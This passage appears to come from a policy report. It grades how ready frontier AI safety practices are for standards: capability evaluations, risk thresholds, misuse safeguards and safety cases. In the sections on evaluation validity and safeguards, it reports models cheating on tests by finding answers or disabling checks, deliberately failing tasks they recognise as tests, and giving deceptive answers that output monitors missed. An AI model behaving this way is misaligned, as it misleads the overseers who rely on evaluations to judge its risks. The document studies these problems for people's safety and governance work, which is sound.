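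A joint assessment doesn't answer the question either, because it produces only one result. In July 2026 the British and American institutes assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives success rates with 95% intervals on a benchmark where models must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Reporting the intervals is good practice, but intervals of this kind usually reflect chance in the tasks and runs, and would not show whether a third institute would have got a different answer.

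Outsiders often lack the materials to reproduce developers' safety claims. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, describe an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the greatest consequences are the hardest to reproduce. Developers often release the questions when they report a score on a general knowledge test, but when they report that a model gives no significant help with weapons, they almost never publish the protocol or their reason for choosing the threshold. The paper cites an index in which developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025 and none adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data.

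Some evaluations are designed to be reproducible. In one, Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that results would be reproducible. But signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must show that their evaluations in general are reproducible and valid, and readers can confirm much less than that from most published evaluations.

### Does the score track the danger?

A benchmark may not measure the ability it is named for. Kili Technology, which sells data services for AI, cites a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks that found widespread gaps in construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The finding covers benchmarks in general, so it doesn't prove that any particular test for dangerous capabilities is invalid, but it does mean that anyone relying on such a test should first have to show that it is valid.

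According to NAAIMES, one cause is that automatic marking draws evaluators towards abilities that a machine can mark easily, which may not be the ones that matter. In the break-in example, a program can check whether the model reached a protected file, but would have more trouble judging whether a novice could have followed the model's advice.

Models can also score well on an evaluation without having the ability it is meant to measure. NAAIMES lists cases such as finding the answers online, disabling a failing check, or opening a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can block these routes and search the transcripts for cheating. The task sets are still changing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports a new benchmark of chemistry risks, published in October to help government agencies.

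A model that recognises a test is harder to deal with. NAAIMES warns that behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests an evaluation. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, and evaluators should report this. A model may also notice a test without saying so, and measuring unspoken awareness is an open research problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

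A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than usual on a test of conduct, or do worse than it could on a test of dangerous ability. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks in a test of dangerous ability, but recognises half of them as tests and deliberately fails those. Its score falls to 30%. Using 6,000 tasks instead of 60 would narrow the confidence interval to about one percentage point either side of 30%, which would make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

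### Reporting rules and methods that predict harm

Reporting rules are much closer to maturity than methods for predicting harm. A rule could require the developer to state the model version and host, the settings, the number of attempts, how it counted successes, and whether safeguards were on. An inspector can check each of these against the logs. Developers can report these details before anyone knows whether the test predicts harm, and the details help other people find out.

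Some results are too dangerous to publish in full. According to UK AISI's summary, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, favours openness about purpose and method but lets evaluators withhold sensitive data sets and details of attacks. Vishwarupe and colleagues go further and would limit what a developer can claim according to what it discloses. A developer could publish its materials or show them to approved reviewers in confidence. A developer that did neither could still mention its result, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold. Their proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, but a standard could adopt the same rule.

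Testing for dangerous abilities before release meets the readiness test as a process step, because developers do it routinely. It partly meets the other tests, because support is wide but some large developers have published no framework, and the threat model assumes that testers brought out the AI model's full abilities. Evaluation terms partly meet the tests for agreement and measurement. NIST and NAAIMES both supply definitions, but people still use "benchmark", "evaluation" and "red teaming" in conflicting ways. Reporting rules partly meet every test.

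Methods for scoring AI capabilities partly meet the agreement test. They don't meet the measurement test because their users have not yet shown how much scores differ between laboratories or how closely they correspond to harm. Methods for predicting harm fail almost every test.

In German legal terms, testing for dangerous abilities is at least the state of the art, and a protocol that follows the NIST and NAAIMES guidance probably is too. Predicting harm from a test score belongs to the state of science and technology. A technical specification could now set out the terms, process steps and reporting rules, and a law could require developers to test and disclose. The United States has so far kept such tests voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House settled a framework for them in August, weeks after the summer's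 break-ins.

### How a developer sets a threshold

A developer usually begins with a disaster it wants to prevent and identifies a model ability that would make the disaster much more likely. It describes that ability in words, chooses tests that might reveal it, and decides what safeguards a model with that ability would need.

OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, for example, is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, a model reaches this level if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover flaws that nobody knew about in many "well-protected" systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human directing it step by step. OpenAI had thought earlier that its model Astra might reach the level. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded that Astra did, the first of its models to do so.

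The description contains no number, and nobody has specified how many systems count as "many" or how good a defence must be for a system to count as "well-protected". An experienced security engineer can apply such words sensibly, as a licensing authority can apply an open legal term, but two engineers may disagree. Anthropic and METR disagreed about a threshold for automated research even though they had a great deal of data.

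Developers can also change a threshold when a model approaches it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after Astra neared the Critical level. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) adds that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Astra still received the Critical label. But a rule gives outsiders little protection if the company it binds can rewrite it when a model nears the threshold, which is a reason to make developers publish their thresholds and explain every change.

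Thresholds already have some legal significance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies one process to "catastrophic" risks under California's law and "systemic" risks under the EU AI Act.

### Why a score is not yet a probability of harm

For one kind of attack, the extra harm that a model causes each year is roughly

N × (s₁ − s₀)

where *N* is the number of serious attempts, *s₁* is the share that succeed with the model's help and *s₀* is the share that would have succeeded without it. A full estimate would also multiply by the damage each success does.

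The model in the example scored 60%, which is not one of these three quantities. The score may help an expert estimate *s₁*, but the simulation leaves out the defenders in real networks and the mistakes real criminals make. Suppose experts think there will be between 100 and 10,000 attempts a year, and that the model raises the success rate by between 0.1 and 5 percentage points. There would then be between 0.1 and 500 extra successes a year. Halving the uncertainty of the benchmark score would hardly change that range.

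An uplift study comes closer, because it compares how often two groups of people complete a task, one using the model and the other using only ordinary tools, such as internet search. Such studies need many people when success is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 430 people in each group. For dangerous subjects, they must also use harmless substitute tasks, so the result is still indirect.

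Official guidance on these studies is only starting. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" is the federal government's new term for AI.)

OpenAI has also proposed a broader kind of threshold that several developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the company wants to set limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities and require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one indicator alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to reproduce, but it is an even less direct measure of harm than a score on hacking tasks. The proposal does not specify the exact limit or how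 a developer would pass the first check.

### Three kinds of unsolved problem

A threshold can be unready for different reasons, which need different remedies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, into three kinds: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and failures to properly carry out what people already agree on.

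There seems to be no consensus on how to convert evaluation scores into estimates of harm. A standards committee can't resolve that by voting, but it can publish a technical report and encourage research.

Codifying a practice that conflicts with established methods requires choosing between them. For instance, the usual procedure starts from a product's intended use, which works well for a boiler but poorly for a general-purpose AI model. "Risk" also has two official meanings. ISO's general standard on risk management defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which may be good or bad. The ISO/IEC guide for safety standards defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A safety threshold needs the second meaning, because a company could meet its own objectives and still endanger the public.

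The best reason to codify a practice is that organisations implement it poorly. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Companies could start these lists without new research, though the lists would be imperfect because methods for anticipating misuse are immature.

The number of problems found in an area is weak evidence of its maturity. Ziosi and colleagues point out that they found few problems in some areas because nobody has explored those areas enough to say what is wrong.

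Publishing thresholds in advance, with the action each one triggers, is rated "met" for readiness and "partly met" on the other tests. OpenAI's decision on Astra is part of the operating record. Companies use the names of the levels to mean different things, and assessors can't yet apply them consistently. The level at which a model becomes too dangerous fails the tests for agreement and measurement, and a fixed figure would probably be out of date before its first review. Having thresholds is therefore state of the art. Calculating one from the probability of harm would belong to the state of science and technology, but nobody can currently do it.

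### Safeguards against misuse

Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that check its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for suspicious accounts. Testers usually measure the share of harmful requests that get through. They should also measure the share of harmless requests that are blocked, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

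Catching more dangerous requests tends to mean wrongly flagging more harmless ones, which makes a pass mark hard to choose. If 100 of 10 million requests are dangerous, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms will be real. A regulator who asked for 99% detection might get it, but with many more false alarms and reviewers who stop reading them carefully.

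Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that reported differences in attack success often come from measurement choices. One team may use easier requests than another, or count a vague answer as a success. A limit such as xAI's, under which a model may answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, therefore means little until somebody specifies the questions. Marking can also fail, as in other work Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, where models gave deceptive answers that every output monitor the researchers tested failed to detect.

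Safeguard test results go out of date when the developer updates the model or the filter, when the model gets new tools, and when attackers learn from each other's successes. Even if nothing changes and each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers could report how much time and skill it took to defeat a safeguard, which would be a better guide than a percentage to how well it would resist a determined attacker.

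As a process step, testing safeguards before release and after every important change meets the readiness test and partly meets the others. It is state of the art, and a technical specification could include it or a law could require it. But the measurement methods don't meet the tests for agreement or measurement. Their threat model also fails because a new attack could overturn a result at any time and the methods can't account for this, which also rules out a pass mark. A safeguard that reliably withstands a determined expert belongs to the state of science and technology.

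### Safety cases in older industries

A safety case is an argument based on all of this evidence. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other users now include the car industry, health care and high-rise building. The case begins with a claim, such as "this reactor is safe to operate at this site", and divides it into smaller claims. For each one, engineers give evidence and explain why it supports the claim.

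Writing down the safety argument can expose a weak step. Suppose three protective layers each fail one time in ten. All three fail together one time in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but closer to one time in ten if the failures share a single cause. Testing each layer separately gives the same results in both cases, so readers need the written argument to see which case the engineers assumed.

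In these industries, the safety case starts with the design and continues until the owner retires the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is one of many steps.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability. The company is working on a framework to codify the practices.

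*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in OpenAI's guidelines. The safety case should cover the model's training, the isolation of the environment it runs in, and live monitoring. Someone outside the author's role looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, training pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the case's argument.

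Giving each reviewer a veto and requiring a dissent are good protection against groupthink. But the reviewers are all OpenAI executives, and the company was still introducing these measures when it published them, so it had no record of how they worked.

### What critics say about AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues think that work on AI uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Much of this work covers only whether a finished model is safe to release, and the evidence is that testers found nothing wrong. They argue that nobody in an older industry would accept that without looking at the decisions made during development. They also found an example in which the writers put evidence directly under a claim with no argument connecting the two.

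OpenAI's later guidelines partly address the first objection because they cover training. A separate safety case for each training run could still miss dangers that develop across several runs.

The critics also object to a suggestion that regulators turn safety-case arguments into hard standards. Safety cases are meant for regulation in which the authority sets a goal and the company explains how it will reach it. If every company had to make the same argument, companies would no longer have to think about whether it fits their own systems.

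### Should the structure be codified now?

The best argument for standardising the structure of safety cases is that it takes little effort and makes gaps visible. At present a reader may have to piece together a developer's reasoning from a system card, a framework and a blog post. A standard could require every developer to state its main claim, the supporting claims, the evidence for each, the assumptions, and the strongest objection. Reviewers could then compare two companies' cases and see, for example, that one has no evidence about models that recognise when they are being tested. None of this needs a validated measure of danger. Other industries have used the method for sixty years, and a committee could correct a bad heading within months.

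A safety case without evidence behind it can reassure people wrongly. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that somebody writes to confirm a decision already made. A diagram of the argument may look the same whether the evidence is a thousand reactor-years or a few weeks of tests. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The long record of safety cases in other industries also doesn't automatically transfer to AI, because developers can't list a neural network's possible faults the way engineers can list a valve's.

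Caution is also warranted because small doubts about individual claims compound. If a safety case needs five independent claims to be true and reviewers are 95% sure of each, they should be only 77% sure of the conclusion. A summary that called every claim "well supported" would hide how much doubt remains about the conclusion.

The structure of a safety case is ready for a trial, provided that it includes a dissenting report and allows the conclusion that the developer has not shown the system to be safe. If every case has to end in approval, the likely result is safety only on paper. An authority that receives the cases also needs the power to refuse approval, for the same reason that German nuclear law includes it. But no committee can yet say how strong an argument must be to pass.

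Writing a safety case is settled practice in nuclear power, but for frontier AI it is not yet state of the art on the strict reading, because developers have only begun to do it. The procedure partly meets all five tests. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's risk reports, in which the arguments rest on explicit claims and which have had outside reviews. Methods for judging the strength of a case don't meet the tests for agreement or measurement. An easy first check would be to have two teams review the same case separately.

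### Grades for the four practices

| Part | Agreement | Measures | Threat model | Readiness | Record | What it could bear now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability evaluations** | | | | | | |
| Terms | Partly | Partly | – | – | – | Technical specification |
| Testing before release | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Technical specification; law requiring tests |
| Reporting rules | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Technical specification; law requiring disclosure |
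| Methods of scoring ability | Partly | Not met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Technical report |
| Methods that predict harm | Not met | Not met | Partly | Not met | Not met | Technical report |
| **Thresholds** | | | | | | |
| Names and definitions of levels | Not met | Not met | – | – | – | Technical report |
| Publishing thresholds and the action each triggers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Technical specification; law requiring publication |
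| Judging whether a model has crossed one | Not met | Not met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Technical report |
| The level that is too dangerous | Not met | Not met | Not met | – | Not met | Proposals in a technical report |
| **Safeguards against misuse** | | | | | | |
| Terms, including what counts as a successful attack | Partly | Not met | – | – | – | Technical report |
| Testing before release and after changes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Technical specification; law requiring tests |
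| Methods of measuring strength | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly | Partly | Technical report |
| Acceptable failure rate | Not met | Not met | Not met | – | Not met | Proposals in a technical report |
| **Safety cases** | | | | | | |
| Terms | Partly | Not met | – | – | – | Technical report |
| Structure, dissent and review | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Technical specification, on trial |
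| Methods of judging an argument | Not met | Not met | Partly | Not met | Not met | Technical report |
| How strong a case must be | Not met | Not met | Not met | – | Not met | Proposals in a technical report |
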